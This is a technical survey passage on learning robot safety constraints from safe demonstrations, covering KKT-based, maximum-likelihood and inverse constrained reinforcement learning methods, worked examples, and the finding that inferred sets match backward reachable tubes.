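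A task can also start in front of the wall and end behind it. The supervisor's detour then proves that at least one state on the direct path is forbidden. But if the wall is several steps thick, several states on that path lie inside it, and the detour doesn't show which ones. In Chou and colleagues' experiment with a U-shaped obstacle, the cells proven to be forbidden therefore left out the parts along the long straight edges. A version of the program that also preferred smooth regions recovered the whole U without error, but without proof that every cell in it was forbidden.

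### People do not take the cheapest path

If a supervisor does not take the lowest-cost safe path, a path with lower cost than hers may also be safe, and the inference then produces a false forbidden region. One remedy is to assume that her cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest cost of any safe path. A path is then certain to be unsafe only if it costs less than $J(\tau^*)/(1+\delta)$. A large $\delta$ leaves few paths below this threshold.

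Chou and colleagues tried a softer rule on people who steered a car in a driving simulator, around a box and then between trees. They treated a path as surely unsafe if it cost less than 0.9 times the demonstration. Between 0.9 and 1 times, the probability that the path was unsafe fell steadily:

$$p = 1 - \frac{J(\tau') - 0.9\,J(\tau^*)}{0.1\,J(\tau^*)}$$

If a drive cost 20, a path costing 17 was certainly unsafe and one costing 19 was unsafe with probability 0.5. The program then assigned each cell a probability of being forbidden instead of a 0 or 1. Along the path that cost 19, these probabilities had to add up to at least 0.5.

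The error was higher than in any of the experiments with computed demonstrations, which Chou and colleagues expected because some paths had the wrong label. The experiment also doesn't show that 0.9 is the right number. Using 0.9 amounts to assuming that people drive within about 11% of the optimum. If a driver's route has a cost 20% higher than the best safe route, the best safe route has only 0.83 times the cost of hers, and the program would count it as surely unsafe. A driver who stays far from the box out of caution also looks just like one who has to avoid a larger box.

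### Assuming a shape, 2019

A grid treats every cell separately, so a proof about one cell never applies to another. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two papers from 2019 replace the cells with a shape described by a few numbers $\theta$, such as the coordinates of a box's corners. The learner looks for every $\theta$ that fits the evidence.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, use an interval on a line to explain the gain from assuming a shape for the forbidden region. To add numbers, suppose the supervisor has visited positions 2 and 8, and a more efficient path that the supervisor did not take passes through 4 and 5. If the forbidden region is one interval, it contains 4 or 5 but neither 2 nor 8. It must lie between 2 and 8, which proves that every position below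 2 or above 8 is safe, even though the supervisor never went there. If a later demonstration visits 4, then 5 must be forbidden and everything below 4 is safe.

Knowing the forbidden region's shape also removes the limit on how deep inside it states can be proven forbidden. If the region is known to be a box with sides parallel to the axes, and two states are proven forbidden, then so is every state in the box that has those two at opposite corners.

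These inferences depend on assuming the right shape for the forbidden region. If a second forbidden interval starts at 10, the learner in the example wrongly classifies it as safe. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* builds an unknown shape from boxes, adding one at a time until some arrangement fits the evidence. This gives the smallest number of boxes that could explain the demonstrations, but the true number may be larger because some obstacles may never have influenced a path. If an engineer can set a generous upper limit on the number of boxes, the guarantees still hold, but the method may then prove only small regions safe or forbidden.

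Knowing which quantity a constraint limits helps even more than knowing its shape. In a 2018 test, a simulated vehicle on hilly ground had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided the range of possible slopes, rather than the map, into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. This approach requires someone to suspect beforehand that the constraint concerns slope.

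### Multipliers, 2020

Sampling fails when trajectories that score better than the demonstration are hard to find, and it assumes that the supervisor found the best possible path. People often settle for a path they cannot improve by small changes. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, assume only that the demonstrated path is optimal in this weaker sense. They use the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions* (KKT conditions), a set of equations and inequalities that a constrained optimum normally satisfies.

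Suppose a robot slides along a rail towards a target at 3 metres, with cost $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$, and an unknown wall at $\theta$ requires $x \le \theta$. The supervisor stops the robot at 2 metres. The conditions involve a *multiplier* $\lambda$, which measures how hard the wall holds the robot back:

$$\begin{aligned} x &\le \theta && \text{the robot is on the safe side}\\ \lambda &\ge 0 && \text{the wall only pushes back}\\ \lambda(x-\theta) &= 0 && \text{the wall pushes only on contact}\\ (x-3) + \lambda &= 0 && \text{the push balances the pull of the target} \end{aligned}$$

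At $x = 2$, the last line gives $\lambda = 1$. Since $\lambda$ is not zero, the third line gives $\theta = 2$, so the wall is where the robot stopped. The multiplier also measures how fast the best achievable cost would fall if the wall moved back slightly, which here is 1 per metre.

If the robot had stopped at 3 metres, $\lambda$ would be zero and the wall could be anywhere at or beyond 3 metres. So a demonstration reveals a constraint only where the constraint changes what the supervisor does. If a cautious supervisor stops at 1.8 metres, the inference gives $\lambda = 1.2$ and places the wall at 1.8 metres.

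For real trajectories, Chou and colleagues write these conditions for every step of every demonstration, with further multipliers for the dynamics. A solver searches for a shape $\theta$ and a set of multipliers that satisfy all the conditions. Yes-or-no variables record which face of a box, if any, the robot is touching. To check whether a state is proven safe, they add the assumption that it is forbidden and run the solver. If no solution exists, the state is safe.

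The weaker assumption avoids some false alarms. Suppose a supervisor passes a pillar on the left although the path on the right is slightly shorter. Inferring constraints from this detour would wrongly mark something on the right as forbidden. Her path satisfies the KKT conditions without any such constraint, because it is the best among nearby paths.

Less can be proved forbidden when demonstrations are assumed to be only locally optimal rather than globally optimal. In one two-dimensional example, the demonstrations bend around a box. If they are globally optimal, a large part of the box is provably forbidden. If they are only locally optimal, none of it is, because a line of zero thickness touching the middle of each path would explain them equally well. Chou and colleagues prove that global optimality can show everything to be forbidden that local optimality can, given every trajectory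 better than the demonstrations. In practice nobody can sample all of those trajectories, and for systems with complicated dynamics the KKT method, which assumes only local optimality, learned more than sampling did.

The method can also work when the cost is partly unknown. On the rail, if the target could be at 2 metres, the robot may have stopped because it had arrived, and there may be no wall. The result depends on the range of behaviour that the possible costs allow, not on how many unknown numbers they contain. In one test, the cost had two unknown weights, on horizontal and vertical movement, and both could be negative. The supervisor might therefore have been trying to make her path as long as possible, and the method proved nothing. In another test, the cost had 20 unknown weights but always penalised movement, and the method recovered the entire obstacle.

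One experiment used five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to infer 15 numbers for a simulated seven-jointed arm that serves drinks. The numbers described the counter, the cabinet, the permitted tilt of the glass and a box of personal space around the customer. The solver took 17.2 seconds to find them, and about 16 seconds more to check a single state. Because people don't satisfy the conditions exactly, the solver minimised the violations instead, so the proof that the learned regions are correct no longer applies.

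In 2022, Chou, Wang and Berenson represented the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered data and the uncertainty at each point. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, explain that this loosened the requirement for a known shape, but the method scales poorly with the amount of data and still needs known dynamics.

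### Counterfactual KKT, October 2026

Zhang and colleagues drop both requirements. They know the reward $r$ but neither the dynamics nor the shape of the constraint, and they learn the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. They train one neural network, $\hat f$, on the recorded transitions to predict the next state, and another, $\hat c$, to represent the constraint, where $\hat c \le 0$ means safe.

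Part of the training loss applies the KKT conditions to recorded transitions. For one transition, the reward, the constraint and the dynamics combine into

$$\hat L_t = -r(x_t,u_t) + \tilde\lambda_t\,\hat c(x_t,u_t) + \tilde\nu_t^\top\big(\hat f(x_t,u_t) - x_{t+1}\big),$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KKT}} = \mathbb E\Big[\,\|\nabla_{x,u}\hat L_t\|^2 + 10\max(\hat c,0)^2 + 0.01\,(\tilde\lambda_t\hat c)^2 + 0.1\,|\hat c|\,\Big].$$

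The first term corresponds to the balance of forces on the rail. The second keeps recorded states on the safe side, and the third expresses the rule that a constraint exerts force only on contact. The last term keeps $\hat c$ near zero on the recordings, which places the learned boundary close to the demonstrated states. This partly restores the assumption that states outside the data are unsafe.

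The multiplier is cruder than in the rail example. Instead of solving for it, the method sets $\tilde\lambda_t = 100\,\sigma(\hat c)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore always 50 at the learned boundary, however strongly the reward favors crossing it. Zhang and colleagues tried the exact conditions over whole trajectories, but training broke down numerically on two tasks and the reward collapsed on the others.

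The other part of the loss uses behaviour that would have been better than the demonstration:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Make 64 copies of the controls and add random noise to each.
3. Use $\hat f$ to predict where each copy leads from the same starting state, and where the original controls lead.
4. Add up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate $\hat V$ of the reward still to come from the final state.
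5. Keep the copies that score higher than the original.

The estimate $\hat V$ is there to reject a copy that sprints for 24 steps and then falls over. If $S$ is the set of copies kept, $H = 24$ and $m$ is a positive margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \max\Big(m - \frac1H\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat c\big(x_h^{(k)},u_h^{(k)}\big),\; 0\Big)^2.$$

This pushes the average of $\hat c$ along each better-scoring copy above zero, for the same reason as with the sampled paths of 2018. If a copy stayed safe throughout and the robot then continued in the best safe way, the whole trajectory would be safe and better than the supervisor's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a globally optimal supervisor, exact dynamics and an exact $V$, so the proof needs the strong assumption that the 2020 method had avoided. The proof also shows only that at least one step of the copy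 is forbidden, while the loss raises the average over all 24 steps, including any harmless ones.

### What it recovered

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover together. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, and ICSDICE, a method based on reinforcement learning that also trains on runs that may break the constraint, averaged 0.43. The comparison counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so it tested whether a method ranks positions correctly but not whether it puts the boundary at the right level. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4 to 9% of its time in forbidden places with Counterfactual KKT and 14 to 21% with ICSDICE.

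The harder tests use simulated walking robots, each with a hidden limit. The table gives the number of forbidden steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, how far back it may go | 83.0 | 54.3 |
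| Two-legged, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The improvement is consistent, but the two-legged robot still broke its limit in about 7% of steps. Zhang and colleagues also learned only the constraint from safe data. To train the robots' policies, they used it to filter a larger dataset that included 200,000 transitions from worse policies, some of them unsafe.

They also trained the network with each part of the loss alone. With only the KKT part, it did little better than chance at telling safe from forbidden states on four of the five robots, as the argument about safe data predicts, since that part uses only safe states. With only the better-scoring copies, it ranked states well but rejected every transition in the test data, because nothing in the loss indicated where the safe side was. With both parts, the share of transitions it accepted was much closer to the true share of safe ones,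 though still too low on all five robots.

When the form of the constraint is known, a solver can replace the network, and one demonstration is enough to estimate a single number. The half-cheetah may not go further back than $-3$, and the method estimated this limit as $-2.98$. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it estimated $-2.05$, which forbids almost a metre of safe ground. ICSDICE's estimate for that robot was $-3.99$, an error of similar size that would let the robot enter the forbidden region.

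Knowing the reward matters too. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, which worked much better when its slopes also matched those of the true reward. On the half-cheetah, this reduced the number of forbidden steps from 133.5 to 51.1. But someone who doesn't know the reward would not have the true slopes to match.

### Can the learned dynamics be trusted off the path?

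The better-scoring copies exist only in the predictions of $\hat f$, which has seen nothing but the supervisor's transitions. This creates a second problem of missing data. Suppose the true dynamics are $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and the supervisor always applies $u_t = -0.5x_t$. Every recording then satisfies all three of these models:

$$\hat f(x,u) = x + u, \qquad \hat f(x,u) = 0.5x, \qquad \hat f(x,u) = -u$$

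From $x = 1$ with the supervisor's control of $-0.5$, all three correctly predict 0.5, but with a control of 0 they predict 1, 0.5 and 0. If the supervisor always does the same thing in the same state, the effect of the control is indistinguishable from the effect of the state in the data, and the copies depend on separating the two.

The copies also stray far from the supervisor's controls. On the walking robots, controls range from $-1$ to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so at least 62% of the noisy values land on one of the limits at each of the 24 steps.

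Despite this, most of the labels were right. Zhang and colleagues checked the copies they had kept against the true constraints. Depending on the robot, 92 to 100% of the copies contained at least one forbidden state, and 75 to 100% of all their states were forbidden. Part of this success comes from the tasks. For the two-legged robot, 97% of the states in the copies were forbidden, but so were about 74% of the states in the ordinary data from worse policies. The check also applies the true constraint to predicted states, so it doesn't show that the real robot would have reached them.

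Some errors in $\hat f$ are harmless or even useful. A model trained without examples of collisions may predict that the robot passes straight through a wall. The path through the wall then scores higher than the detour, so the method correctly marks it as forbidden. Other errors make the inferred constraints wrong. If $\hat f$ overestimates how sharply a car can turn, it predicts a shortcut that the supervisor could not have driven, and the method wrongly forbids the ground along it. If $\hat f$ underestimates how sharply the car can turn, the method misses a real shortcut and the evidence that something along it is dangerous.

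For the version that estimates a single number, Zhang and colleagues bound how much the estimate changes when the weights of $\hat f$ change slightly. The bound holds only near the weights they start from, so it does not cover a model that fits the recordings perfectly but is badly wrong elsewhere. They acknowledge as a limitation that the method depends on $\hat f$ away from the demonstrations. Adding noise to the supervisor's controls during recording, as DART does, would rule out some of the wrong models, because similar states would appear with different controls. But the noise has to stay small near the forbidden region, so the model would still have to extrapolate there.

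## Constraint inference by reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2026

The optimal-control methods treat a path that beats the demonstration as evidence of danger. Finding such paths requires a model of the dynamics, and the methods produce false conclusions when the supervisor is only slightly careless. Reinforcement learning researchers started from the same idea but assigned every path a probability, to allow for a supervisor who sometimes takes a slightly worse path for no particular reason. Later, they also used a simulated robot to search for the better paths by trial and error.

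### A likelihood that contains the safe region

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the *maximum-entropy* model of behaviour. It assumes that the supervisor picks a trajectory at random from those that stay in $K$, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward $r(\tau)$:

$$p(\tau \mid K) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(K)} \;\text{ if } \tau \text{ stays in } K, \qquad Z(K) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ in } K} e^{r(\tau')}$$

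Any trajectory that leaves $K$ has probability zero. If we multiply all the rewards by a large number, the supervisor almost always takes the best safe path, as the 2018 method assumed. If we multiply them by a number near zero, she chooses almost at random among the safe paths.

For $N$ independent demonstrations that all stay in $K$, the likelihood is

$$p(D \mid K) = \frac{1}{Z(K)^N}\prod_{i=1}^N e^{r(\tau_i)}.$$

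The likelihood here depends on $K$ because the model specifies how the supervisor's policy depends on $K$. In the earlier argument about safe demonstrations, $K$ dropped out of the likelihood once her policy was fixed. The product does not change with $K$, so the most likely safe region is the one with the smallest $Z(K)$ that contains every demonstration. Forbidding a path removes its term from $Z(K)$, and paths with higher reward have larger terms.

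Suppose four routes lead from a door to a desk, with lengths of 5, 6, 7 and 9 metres, and the reward is minus the length. The supervisor drives the 7-metre route five times. The weights of the four routes, relative to the shortest, are $1$, $e^{-1} = 0.368$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4} = 0.018$.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the 7-metre route | Likelihood of five such demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
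| None | 8.9% | 0.0000056 |
| 5 m | 26% | 0.0012 |
| 5 m and 6 m | 88% | 0.53 |
| 5 m, 6 m and 9 m | 100% | 1 |

Forbidding the two shorter routes makes the demonstrations about 95,000 times as likely. If the 9-metre route is forbidden too, the likelihood less than doubles, because she would rarely have taken that route anyway.

This gives us the number that was missing from the earlier odds calculation, the probability $q$ that the demonstrations would miss a region $R$ even if it were safe. If $p_R$ is the model's probability that one run enters $R$ when $R$ is allowed, then forbidding $R$ changes the likelihood by the factor

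$$\left(\frac{Z(K)}{Z(K \setminus R)}\right)^{N} = \frac{1}{(1-p_R)^N} = \frac1q.$$

We can compute $q$ from the model only by assuming that we know the supervisor's reward and how closely she follows it. If the 6-metre route is safe but crosses a bump that she dislikes as much as two extra metres, its true weight is $e^{-3}$, and the calculation overstates the evidence that the route is forbidden.

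The formula also assumes that each control has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, it treats the supervisor as choosing the whole trajectory, including the parts determined by chance. Methods from 2021 on address this with a version of the model in which she chooses only her controls.

### Why the search needs a preference for few constraints

In the table, the likelihood is highest when every route except the demonstrated one is forbidden. More generally, Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of states and controls may be forbidden, forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations always maximizes the likelihood. Maximum likelihood alone therefore leads back to the assumption that anything not demonstrated is unsafe.

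Their remedy is to add constraints one at a time and stop early. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, a single control or a single feature, such as being on a certain kind of ground. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no constraints beyond the known ones.
2. Compute how the supervisor would behave under the current constraints.
3. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, compute the share of these predicted runs that would violate it at least once.
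4. Add the candidate with the largest share.
5. Stop when a new constraint no longer brings the predictions much closer to the demonstrations.

Step 5 measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are equal. In the example, all the demonstrations follow one route, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of that route's predicted probability. It starts at 2.42. Forbidding the 5-metre route lowers it by 1.07, forbidding the 6-metre route by another 1.22, and forbidding the 9-metre route by the last 0.13. The algorithm forbids the 9-metre route with a threshold of 0.1, the value that Scobee and Sastry used in their main results, but not with a threshold of 0.2.

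They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but as a result the algorithm would forbid the 9-metre route as readily after one demonstration as after a hundred. If she would otherwise take a route 12% of the time, one run that misses it is almost no evidence that it is forbidden, whereas a hundred runs that all miss it are strong evidence. More demonstrations still help because they are more likely to include the harmless routes, which keeps the algorithm from forbidding them.

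Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best combination, since two constraints may block many of the same paths. Scobee and Sastry prove that the first two constraints chosen this way block paths whose total probability is at least 75% of what the best pair would block. For longer lists, this guarantee falls towards 63%.

In a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden control and several forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a robot heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely move that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

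Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, which helps separate what people want from what they avoid. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the space but did not mark all of its cells as forbidden, though the marked cells made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were free.

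The algorithm excludes any constraint that even one demonstration violates, so a single careless demonstration can make it miss a real constraint. If one volunteer had stepped over a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that corner as forbidden.

### Two alternating steps with neural networks

Checking each state separately requires a finite list of states. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates a pendulum, a continuous system, with a finite table of states and reports that constraints inferred in the table transfer well to the original system. But such a table becomes too large for a robot with many joints.

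Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a neural network. The network $\zeta_\theta(x,u)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that control $u$ is allowed in state $x$. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps:

$$\zeta_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta_\theta(x_t,u_t)$$

Putting this score in place of the yes-or-no condition gives the average log-likelihood

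$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[r(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log \int e^{r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Nobody can compute the integral over all trajectories directly. Its slope is easier, because differentiating the logarithm turns it into an average over the behaviour of a robot that maximises reward under the current constraint:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L = \bar g_{\text{supervisor}} - \bar g_{\text{learner}}, \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

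Here $g(\tau)$ is the change to the network that raises the score of $\tau$ fastest, and the bars denote averages over the demonstrations and over the learner's runs.

The first term raises the scores of what the supervisor did, and the second lowers the scores of what the learner $\pi_\theta$ does. Where both do the same thing equally often, the terms cancel. Training alternates between two steps. The *forward* step uses reinforcement learning to train the learner to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The *backward* step updates the constraint by comparing the learner's runs with the demonstrations.

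On the four routes, the first learner would mostly take the 5-metre route, and the backward step would mark something on that route. The next learner would mostly take the 6-metre route, and so on until a learner behaved like the supervisor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same alternation as the field's common framework.

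The network could still fit the demonstrations by forbidding too much, so Anwar and colleagues add a penalty whenever its scores fall below 1. This penalty serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's early stopping, and the user again has to choose its weight.

Training a new learner in every round is slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse old runs for several backward steps and reweight each recorded step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. A step whose score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 since the run counts a quarter as much. They stop reusing the runs once the old and new learners differ too much.

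The tests used two simulated walking robots, one with 18 numbers in its state and one with 113. Both robots walk backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. The method matched the supervisor's performance on both robots, as did a variant of adversarial imitation learning that was given the reward.

The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to other robots. One was a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, and the other was a point that moves in a circle. The point has no joints, so they had to relearn the constraint for it from position alone. Robots trained with their constraint reached expert-level reward. Robots trained with the constraint from adversarial imitation never entered the forbidden region, but they earned even less than robots trained with no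 constraint, because the constraint forbade too many harmless states. A constraint can therefore reproduce the original behaviour perfectly and still misclassify states that behaviour never reaches.

### The learner has to try the forbidden route

The backward step can mark a route as forbidden only after a learner has taken it. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bridges to a goal. The lower bridge is quicker but has a lion on it, so the supervisor, who knows about the lion, takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so the learner crosses the lower bridge there. Comparing its path with the supervisor's then shows that something must be wrong with the lower bridge.

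This is harmless in a simulator, which has to predict correctly how the robot moves and how much reward it earns, but does not have to include the danger. Without a simulator, a physical robot would have to attempt the lower bridge. Even after several rounds, the learner may violate constraints that the network has not learned yet.

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, object that earlier methods allow unlimited sampling from the environment, which is infeasible when collecting data is dangerous or expensive. Their method, ICSDICE, uses only recorded data. It estimates *superior distributions*, which describe how often a policy that earned more reward than the supervisor would visit each state, and searches these distributions for constraints.

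Such an estimate comes from reweighting the recordings. Suppose a log contains 100 runs from the door to the desk, of which 10 took the 5-metre route, 20 the 6-metre route and 70 the 7-metre route. If we give each 5-metre run a weight of 10 and the others a weight of zero, the log describes a policy that always takes the 5-metre route, without any new runs. The places where this policy goes and the supervisor does not are candidates for the forbidden region. ICSDICE also favours sparse constraints, for the same reason as the methods above.

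But reweighting the logged runs cannot add a route that is missing from the log. If the log contains only the supervisor's runs, the learner cannot use it to find out what reward driving 5 metres would have earned. Either the unsafe exploration must already have happened, perhaps under a worse controller, or a model must be used to predict the missing runs, as Zhang and colleagues do.

### Many tasks with one constraint

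Even a perfect search for better paths leaves several constraints that explain the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by using many tasks that share one constraint. They treat the inference as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The policy player trains one learner for each task to earn high reward. The constraint player chooses a cost function $c$ that assigns high cost to the learners' behavior and low cost to the supervisor's.

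Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, write the constraint player's choice after $n$ rounds with $M$ tasks as

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac1M\,\mathbb E_{i \sim [n]}\sum_{k=1}^M \big[J(\pi_{k,i},c) - J(\pi_k^*,c)\big],$$

where $\pi_{k,i}$ is the learner for task $k$ in round $i$ and $\pi_k^*$ is the supervisor's policy for that task. The policy player then retrains each learner to earn the most reward while keeping its cost under $\hat c$ within a limit.

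A second task can distinguish between constraints that score equally on the first. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two places on a kitchen floor. In the first task, the learner drives across both and the supervisor across neither, so forbidding $a$ and forbidding $b$ each earn the constraint player one point. In the second task, the learner drives across $a$ and the supervisor across $b$. Forbidding $a$ now earns an average of $(1+1)/2 = 1$ over the two tasks, and forbidding $b$ earns $(1-1)/2 = 0$. The supervisor had a reason to visit $b$ in the second task, and her visit shows that $b$ is allowed.

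Averaging over all earlier rounds keeps the game from cycling. Once the learner avoids $a$, its latest runs contain no evidence against $a$. A constraint player that used only those runs could drop the constraint, and the next learner would drive across $a$ again.

The approach requires the constraint to be the same in every task. If one task is to carry a full cup of coffee and another is to put away an empty bowl, the supervisor may tilt the bowl freely. Unless the state includes what the vessel contains, the learner may infer from her runs that tilting is always allowed, and spill the coffee. The approach also takes a lot of computation, because every round requires reinforcement learning for every task.

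### When the reward is unknown

The methods so far assume that the learner knows the reward. With an unknown reward, an observer usually cannot recover it from behaviour even without constraints. One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number $\Phi(x)$ and adds to every step the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t).$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the desk, the robot earns a bonus for moving closer and loses the same amount for moving away. Over a whole run, the bonuses and losses add up to $\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$. This total is the same for every route from the door to the desk, so the best route does not change.

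Earlier work had shown that the behaviour of a supervisor who follows the maximum-entropy model without constraints determines the reward up to shaping terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that this is generally no longer true when constraints are active, meaning that they change what the supervisor does. They also showed that a limit on a cost $C$ leads to the same behaviour as subtracting a penalty $\xi C$ from the reward. This penalty is usually not a shaping term, because it does not cancel over a run. For example, it applies to a route across a forbidden rug but not to a route around it.

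Even an observer who knows about the limit cannot tell how much of the detour it causes. If half the penalty already comes from the supervisor's own preferences, the limit only has to supply the other half, and she drives the same way.

One could accept this ambiguity and learn only a corrected reward. Qadri and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hugessen and colleagues that, for some classes of constraint, inferring the constraint from a single task reduces to ordinary reward inference, which is simpler to implement. Yue et al. (2025) compare the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the corrected reward is easier to learn but may fail to keep the policy safe in a new environment, where a transferred constraint does better. For example, a penalty that kept the robot off the rug when the detour was 3 metres may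 be too low if someone moves a cupboard and the detour becomes 8 metres.

A method by Lindner, Chen and colleagues from 2024 avoids the reward altogether. It describes each policy by its average features and, as Qadri and colleagues summarise it, requires the policy for a new task to lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrated ones, the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose the true cost is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $w$, and $f_k$ is the vector of average features in task $k$. If every demonstration keeps its cost within a limit $\beta$, then so does any weighted average of them:

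$$w^\top f_k \le \beta \text{ for all } k \;\Rightarrow\; w^\top\sum_k \alpha_k f_k = \sum_k \alpha_k\, w^\top f_k \le \beta, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

For example, suppose one task involves 4 seconds on a rug and none near a person, and another involves 6 seconds near a person and none on the rug. A new policy that averages 2 seconds on the rug and 3 near a person is safe for every weighting of rug time and time near a person that is consistent with the demonstrations. A policy that averages 4 and 6 seconds might not be. This holds whether or not the supervisor was efficient, because the argument doesn't depend on why she acted as she did.

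This is the rubber band from the half-space example, stretched around average behaviour instead of visited states. How well the method works depends on the features. Suppose two demonstrations pass a post, one on each side. If the features are the robot's average coordinates, the midpoint of the two demonstrations' features can match a robot that drives into the post. The guarantee fails because the cost of hitting a post is not a weighted sum of coordinates. If the features are the time spent in each cell of a grid, both demonstrations have zero in the post's cell, and so does every average of them. The same is true of every other unvisited cell, so the method forbids them all.

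### The inferred set is a backward reachable tube

Qadri and colleagues concluded that these methods, when they work perfectly, recover the backward reachable tube rather than the forbidden region itself. The tube is the set of states from which the robot can no longer avoid the forbidden region.

They argue that a supervisor who always avoids $K^C$ can never enter the tube, because she would then end up in $K^C$. Anyone who avoids the tube also avoids $K^C$, which is part of it. The instructions to avoid $K^C$ and to avoid the tube therefore allow exactly the same policies, so the best policy under one is also the best under the other, and no safe demonstration can distinguish them.

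This leaves open which of the two an algorithm will return. Qadri and colleagues consider a single task in which both the supervisor and the learner receive a bonus for randomness. In the first round there is no constraint, so the learner visits every state with some positive probability. Let $\rho_0(x)$ and $\rho^*(x)$ be the frequencies with which the learner and the supervisor visit $x$. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

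$$\hat c(x) = \log\frac{\rho_0(x)}{\rho^*(x)}.$$

$\hat c$ is about 0.69 for a state that the learner visits twice as often as the supervisor, and infinite for a state that the supervisor never visits. She never visits the tube, and the proof assumes that her randomness takes her to every state outside it, so the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

The proof depends mainly on the last assumption, that the supervisor's support is every state outside the tube. The algorithm marks the states she never visits, which match the tube only because of this assumption. The reward affects how often she visits a state but not whether she visits it, so the proof does not use the evidence from detours. If a real supervisor never pushed the cylinder into the far corner, the same classifier would mark the corner as unsafe.

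Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest that demonstrations of many tasks come closer to it. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 methods for inferring constraints and classifies 12 of them as assuming full coverage.

Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1 while disturbances pushed it. An agile version could change its forward speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. Both had a base forward speed of 0.6, so the agile car could reverse at 0.9 but the other only at 0.1, much slower than the disturbances could push it. The team computed the true tube for each car on a grid of eight million points, then ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 pairs of start and goal.

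The set inferred for each car resembled that car's tube, which was larger for the less agile car. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies, which often used agile robots, seemed to recover the forbidden region itself. They attribute the remaining errors to start and goal pairs that left parts of the state space uncovered.

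### Moving the constraint to another robot

A tube is specific to one robot's dynamics. At 2 m/s, the braking robot needs 0.5 metres to stop with good brakes and 1 metre with worn ones, so a tube inferred from demonstrations with worn brakes would keep it too far from the wall once it had good ones. Qadri and colleagues predict this excess caution whenever a more agile robot uses a constraint inferred from a less agile one.

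Transfer in the other direction, from good brakes to worn ones, can be dangerous. At 0.8 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, the robot with worn brakes is outside the set inferred from good brakes, but it will crash. A monitor that checks only whether the current state is in the set would not raise an alarm in time. The transfer works if the engineer trains a new policy on the robot with worn brakes and requires it never to enter the set, because the policy then learns to start braking a metre from the wall.

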